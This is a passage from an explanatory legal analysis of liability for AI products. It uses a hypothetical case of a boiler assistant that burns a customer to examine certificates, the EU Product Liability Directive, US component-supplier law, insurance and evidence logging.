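Open-weight developers resemble DuPont, since they may earn nothing from a download that later leads to a lawsuit. Under a similar law for AI models, the developer of the boiler model could leave the case early by showing that its files matched the published hashes and that its refusal score was accurate under the stated conditions. Such a law would reward developers for making accurate claims, but it would also reward them for making very few, as the AI LEAD Act's warranty rule does. Implant makers can demand detailed specifications before they buy, but a builder that downloads a free model usually has to accept whatever the developer provides. The law would therefore have to specify what developers must disclose, including dangerous failures they know about.

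DuPont also had no special knowledge of how jaw implants would behave in patients, whereas a developer may know more than anyone else about its model's faults. Protecting suppliers can leave victims without compensation. If the Act had applied to Vitek's patients, most would have had only a bankrupt company to sue. The burned customer could be in the same position if the builder had £200,000 and the boiler maker had gone out of business.

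### Where the comparison fails

A drug certificate covers only whether a batch matches the product that regulators approved. The maker normally has to test a new drug on patients before regulators approve it, so the Qualified Person doesn't need to repeat those trials and can concentrate on whether the batch is the same drug, made properly. Much of that is measurable. For example, heparin's average molecular weight must be between 15,000 and 19,000.

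The boiler builder can check its copy of version 2 more easily than any drug maker can check a batch, because a matching hash shows that the copy is exact. But nobody has run the equivalent of a clinical trial on version 2 as an adviser to householders, so even an exact copy might be unsafe for that use. The builder has to run the trial and check the hash itself, and repeat the trial after every change.

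The law also restricts who can supply drugs. Wholesalers and pharmacies need licences, and a doctor decides who gets a prescription. Doctors sometimes use drugs for purposes regulators never approved, as they did with terbutaline, but they are trained and can lose their licences. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model and offer it to the public as an expert on gas boilers.

A drug-style certificate would therefore work best for a product that seldom changes and is restricted to certain users, such as a boiler assistant with fixed weights and instructions that only registered engineers can use. The builder could test that version thoroughly and then check that the host was still serving it. Opening the assistant to householders would be like allowing a prescription drug to be sold over the counter. Before allowing that, regulators want evidence that ordinary people can use the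 drug safely on their own.

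## Whether a certificate changes who pays for harm

A certificate matters much more to how companies divide the compensation for harm than to the injured person's claim against them, especially in Europe. Suppose every company in the boiler case had signed accurate certificates and the customer was still burned. She would seek compensation from whichever companies the law makes liable, and those companies would then argue over how much each should pay.

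### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), makes manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products even if nobody was careless. It expressly covers software, including AI systems. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a correction moved the start forward by a day, so the new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An earlier product, such as a boiler assistant launched in November 2026, would stay under the 1985 directive that the new one replaces, unless a substantial modification later made it a new product.

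The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. In August, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an earlier stage and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, although it is outside the EU (CMS, *Transposition Time*).

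Ireland had not published a draft law by August. If the accident happened there before a new law was in place, the customer could not enforce the directive directly against a private company. An Irish court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as it could, and the customer might also have a claim against the state for missing the deadline.

### Whether bad advice can be a defective product

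Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, but information is not. The boiler case could depend on that distinction, because the customer was harmed by following written advice.

In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that a mistake in an Austrian newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column told readers to leave grated horseradish on painful joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a bad skin reaction. The boiler maker would argue that its assistant also supplied only text.

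The customer has a better case than the newspaper's reader. Under the directive, software can cause damage "through its execution", and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The assistant also wrote its answer for her and her boiler, whereas a newspaper prints the same column for everyone. But the directive is too new for any court to have settled the point.

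If her claim under the directive failed, she could still bring one under other law, such as negligence, but without the directive's help with proof. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling from June 2026 that made Google liable for false answers in its AI search summaries. The court rejected Google's defence that users can check the answers. A Canadian tribunal had earlier held Air Canada responsible for a discount that its chatbot promised. Neither case was about physical injury.

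The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that several members of the European Parliament see gaps in the current law and that some want new legislation. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, maintains that the AI Act is enough to handle the risks from autonomous agents.

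### A certificate is not a defence

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and the needs of its intended users. Warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe, so the boiler maker could not avoid liability by telling customers to consult an engineer.

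Holding a certificate is not one of the defences the directive lists for companies. Even obeying safety law is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. The builder's certificate might truthfully state that the assistant gives dangerous answers to fewer than 1% of gas questions, but if the assistant was defective, the builder would still be liable to the customer who received one of those answers.

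A certificate could even help the victim. If the boiler maker advertised that registered engineers had approved the assistant, the public could reasonably expect more of it. A court can also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. A second victim might use matching hashes to show that she used the same model file as the first, but she would also need to show that the instructions and filter were the same.

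The boiler maker's best chance of paying less is probably to show that the customer was also at fault. A court may reduce her damages if, for example, she ignored a clear warning not to touch the valve.

### Which companies she can claim from

The directive has no categories for fine-tuners or hosts, so a court would have to fit the five companies into the directive's general categories. The table shows the likely result if the assistant carries the boiler maker's name.

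| Company | Why it might be liable | Its most promising defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model is a component, and it made the assistant defective | The builder's design caused the defect, or the model probably had no defect at release |
| Tuning service | It produced the tuned model, another component | It followed the builder's instructions, including the choice of manuals |
| Builder | It made the assistant | The assistant gave the safety people could expect |
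| Host | The assistant cannot work without its service, which counts as a component | It served the file the builder chose, without making it less safe |
| Boiler maker | It presents itself as the manufacturer | The same as the builder's |

The customer can claim the full amount from any company that is liable, and no contract or national law may cap or exclude her claim. If the developer is outside the EU, she may also be able to claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

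Liability depends a lot on whose name is on the product. If the assistant carried only the builder's name, the boiler maker might be just a distributor. A distributor is liable only if no manufacturer or other responsible company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the customer's request. The boiler maker could therefore name the builder and leave the customer to claim from a company with €200,000 in the bank.

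Denmark's draft law would be stricter. According to the law firm Covington (2025), it would make distributors liable unless they can show that nobody, including companies further up the chain, was negligent. A certificate from the builder might help the boiler maker show that it chose the assistant carefully, but the boiler maker would still be liable if the builder was negligent.

### When a changed model becomes someone else's product

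A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it commercially, becomes liable as its manufacturer. Some products have their own legal test for what counts as substantial. Where they don't, a modification must meet both of these conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
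- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

This test does not depend on how much compute the modification used. A fine-tune on 100 examples that removed a model's refusals could qualify, although its compute would be far below the AI Act's one-third threshold.

Under the first condition, if the developer's risk assessment covers fine-tuning on repair manuals, as Williams and colleagues would want, that change is no longer unforeseen and may not count as a substantial modification. A careless developer that foresaw nothing could therefore be better off, at least on this point.

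A permission claim could also extend the developer's liability. If a manufacturer authorises or consents to a modification, the modification counts as within its control, and it cannot then escape liability by showing that the defect came later. Many licences for open-weight models expressly allow people to modify the models. Treating a general licence as consent to every change made by strangers would be harsh, and courts may well decline to do so. Until they decide, developers have a reason to state precisely which modifications they permit.

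### Where records can release a developer

A developer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. A signed record identifying version 2 would be very useful for this. If version 2 declined to answer the customer's question but the tuned model answered it, the developer would have good evidence that the fault came later. If version 2 also explained how to adjust the valve, the same record would help the customer.

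This defence is more useful to developers that publish their weights, because they cannot update the copies others have downloaded. Companies remain liable for later defects in software they still control, including those caused by updates. A developer that sells access to its own model can change it at any time, so it probably cannot rely on the model's condition at release.

Component makers have another defence if the product's design, or instructions from the product's manufacturer, caused the defect. The developer could point to the builder's decision to train on engineers' manuals and offer the result to householders. A use limit in the licence would support that argument by showing that the developer had warned against this design. But the defence would be hard to sustain if the unmodified model gave the same advice to strangers.

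Companies can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. This defence would be hard to maintain if testing the model with questions about gas for an afternoon would have revealed the fault. Countries may drop the defence, and Covington reports that Finland's draft does not include it.

### Free models and commercial ones

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the boiler model came from volunteers, the builder, not the volunteers, would be liable for its defects.

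A free download can still be commercial. The directive covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business, and a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service has an obvious business reason for doing so. But posting software on an open repository does not by itself make the supply commercial. Courts will have to decide how to treat a large company that gives away a model and earns money from hosting it.

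A developer may lose the exemption if its licence limits how the model can be used. The directive says open-source licences let anyone run, study, change and distribute the software. A licence that forbids gas advice, or requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, may not fit that description. It is also unclear whether publishing a model's weights without its training data and code counts as openly sharing its source code. A developer that adds limits to protect the public could therefore take on more liability than one that adds none.

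### Component suppliers in American law

American product liability law varies from state to state, but many courts draw on a summary published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers. Under that summary, the supplier of a component is liable for harm caused by a defect in the component. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

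A developer that published its weights and never heard from the builder did not participate in the assistant's design, so the customer would have to show that the model itself was defective. The developer would reply that it is not a defect for a general-purpose model to contain information about gas valves. A tuning service that helped design the assistant would be more exposed to liability. Technical advice alone does not normally count as substantial participation, so a developer could probably share its test results with the builder without becoming liable for the whole product.

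The best-known attempt to apply this rule to AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued the app's maker, its founders and Google, where the founders had worked on language models. She alleged that Google had supplied a component of the app.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas and expressions in it. The component claim against Google also survived, because Garcia had alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

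At that stage, the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether Google had taken part in its design. The settlement does not establish what a component supplier should have tested or what share of the damages it should pay. The May ruling could persuade other judges, but they do not have to follow it.

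The judge's distinction between design and ideas would be a problem for the burned customer, because she is complaining about an answer. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. They had sued the publisher, but the court held that product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book. The customer's lawyer would do better to challenge the assistant's design, such as a filter that let gas questions through or the lack of any check on whether she was an engineer.

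A certificate can also give a victim another company to sue. In 1969, a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, the magazine whose seal of approval she had relied on when buying them. An outside tester whose seal appeared beside the boiler assistant could face a similar claim if it had tested carelessly. The customer could not bring such a claim over a certificate that only the builder and the host saw, because she could not have relied on it.

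Since January 2026, companies in California cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously (Software Architecture Gathering, *Accountability, Agency, and the Humans Left Holding the Liability*, 2026). But Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that American law needs further changes before AI companies will answer for what their systems do. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees important gaps in liability for agents, especially the liability of model developers.

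### How the companies divide the bill

Once one company has paid the customer, it can usually seek money from the others. Suppose her damages are €600,000 and she collects the full amount from the boiler maker, which had put the assistant in its control app. An Irish court then assigns 50% of the blame to the builder, 30% to the host and 20% to the boiler maker.

| Situation | Builder pays | Host pays | Boiler maker is left with |
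|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | €300,000 | €180,000 | €120,000 |
| The builder has only €200,000 | €200,000 | €180,000 | €220,000 |
| The boiler maker had agreed not to pursue the builder | Nothing | €180,000 | €420,000 |

The directive specifically allows the agreement in the last row for small software companies. This rule is meant to encourage innovation, and the boiler maker must still pay the customer in full. Covington reports that the German and Slovak drafts left the rule out, and that the German government thought existing contract law made it unnecessary.

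The host might avoid its 30% by using a certificate to show that it served exactly the file the builder had tested. If the host had switched to a different 4-bit file without telling anyone, the builder could use the host's false statement to recover more.

The standard contracts of large AI companies give a builder little help with an injury claim. The table compares the terms OpenAI sets as a developer with those Amazon sets for Bedrock, its model-hosting service, as of 2025.

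| | OpenAI | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| What the indemnity covers | Claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property | Similar claims, for Amazon's own models |
| Effect of fine-tuning | No cover if the customer had no right to use its training files | No cover if the infringement would not have happened without the fine-tuning |
| General cap on liability | The customer's fees for 12 months | The customer's fees for that service for 12 months |

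Fine-tuning therefore limits these indemnities without cancelling them. But neither indemnity covers a burned customer, and OpenAI's terms required its own customers to indemnify it against claims arising from their applications. An open-weight model usually comes with no indemnity.

The caps are also low compared with the damages for a serious injury. A builder that paid its host €3,000 a month could recover at most €36,000 under a 12-month cap, or 6% of the €600,000. The boiler maker never signed the host's contract, so it might be able to claim more from the host than the builder could. A builder with enough bargaining power should ask the host to warrant its claim about the 4-bit file and accept a higher cap if the claim proves false.

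### What insurers will cover

An insurer may not pay for an injury like this one, though many companies would expect it to. Verisk writes standard wording for American insurers. Its new optional clauses, which came into use in January 2026, let an insurer exclude harm arising from generative AI from a general liability policy. If the boiler maker's policy contained the broadest version, the company would have to pay for the burns itself. Reed Smith advises companies selling in the EU to check their policies for such exclusions and for limits on where the cover applies.

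Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, ties its insurance to an audit against a standard it developed, AIUC-1. This is one of the few ways a certificate could increase the amount a customer recovers. With €1 million of cover, a builder with €200,000 in the bank could pay the full €600,000.

An insurer also has a better reason to examine a certificate than an auditor whose client wants a quick pass, because the insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. If the model changes, the insurer can raise the premium or refuse cover. The builder would then need to report each new tuning run or compressed version, which might lead it to keep better records than any voluntary scheme has produced.

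### Trading certificates for protection

Some American lawmakers want to reward disclosure or certification with protection from lawsuits. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their models to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and the main instructions that govern the model's behaviour, and explain the model's known failures to professional users. It would have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure. The protection would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends.

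An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state's attorney general certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defence against claims for injury and property damage.

The strongest reason to offer developers liability protection in exchange for disclosure is that they otherwise have an incentive to disclose as little as possible. The RISE Act also limits its protection to cases where a trained person stands between the model and the client, much as a doctor who receives a drug maker's warning stands between the drug and the patient.

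Granting immunity in exchange for disclosure can easily protect developers too much. In the earlier example of 200 repair assistants, a developer could spend £1 million to prevent £10 million of harm a year. If disclosure costing £20,000 made the developer immune, it could describe the fault accurately and leave it unfixed. The builders might then add their own filters, but some would not, and people harmed by their assistants could no longer sue the developer, the defendant best able to pay.

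Outside certification should be better than disclosure alone, but certifiers would compete for developers' business, and a developer could choose the one with the easiest test. The state could withdraw approval from lenient certifiers, but it would probably identify them only after people got hurt.

Any such protection should end when the certificate no longer describes the product. A certificate for version 2 should not protect the developer against a claim about a compressed model that somebody else has trained on engineers' manuals, unless the defect was in a part the certifier examined. It would also be safer to presume that a certified developer took reasonable care and let the victim prove otherwise. The developer would still benefit, but a victim with good evidence could win.

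### The company that must answer may lack the records

All of these rules depend on someone being able to show what the assistant did. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis for the privacy association IAPP, Jankov and Piernot argue that the organisation that must explain a decision often does not hold the evidence. Companies commonly log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but often leave out the model version, the instructions, the retrieved documents and the settings that shaped the answer. A system's behaviour may also change within months of passing its test.

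In the boiler case, the boiler maker might have the customer's question and the assistant's reply. The builder would know which manual pages the search tool found. Perhaps only the host would know which compressed file was running that evening, and if the host had replaced it since then, asking the question again would prove little.

Under the EU directive, once the customer has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and the defendant may have to compile it into a form she can understand. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses or if the assistant lacked logs that the law required.

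A presumption may also help her if the case is so technical that proving the defect or its link to the burns would be excessively difficult. She then need only show that the defect or the link is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The companies can still try to rebut the presumption. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make the presumption easier to get, according to Reed Smith, but the directive may not allow them to differ from it.

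The disclosure rules apply to defendants, and what other companies must hand over depends on national law. If the claimant sues only the boiler maker, she may not be able to get the host's logs, so a careful lawyer would consider suing the host too. American courts can order companies outside a case to produce documents, but that helps only if the documents still exist.

The presumptions probably help the boiler maker less than the customer. They are for people claiming compensation for their own harm, while national law governs claims between companies. A court could therefore presume that the assistant was defective and order the boiler maker to pay the customer, then require the boiler maker to prove without the presumptions that the host was at fault.

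The boiler maker could prepare for this with contracts that require the builder and the host to log the technical details behind each answer and hand over the log after an accident. Reed Smith similarly advises companies to secure access to information for their defence. To protect customers' privacy, the companies could delete most conversations early and keep only the technical record, but they would need to save the whole exchange once someone reported an injury.

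Under the directive, a customer generally has to sue within three years of learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, and within ten years of the product reaching the market. If a host deletes its logs after 30 days, nobody may be able to trace the fault, and the boiler maker could have to pay for it.
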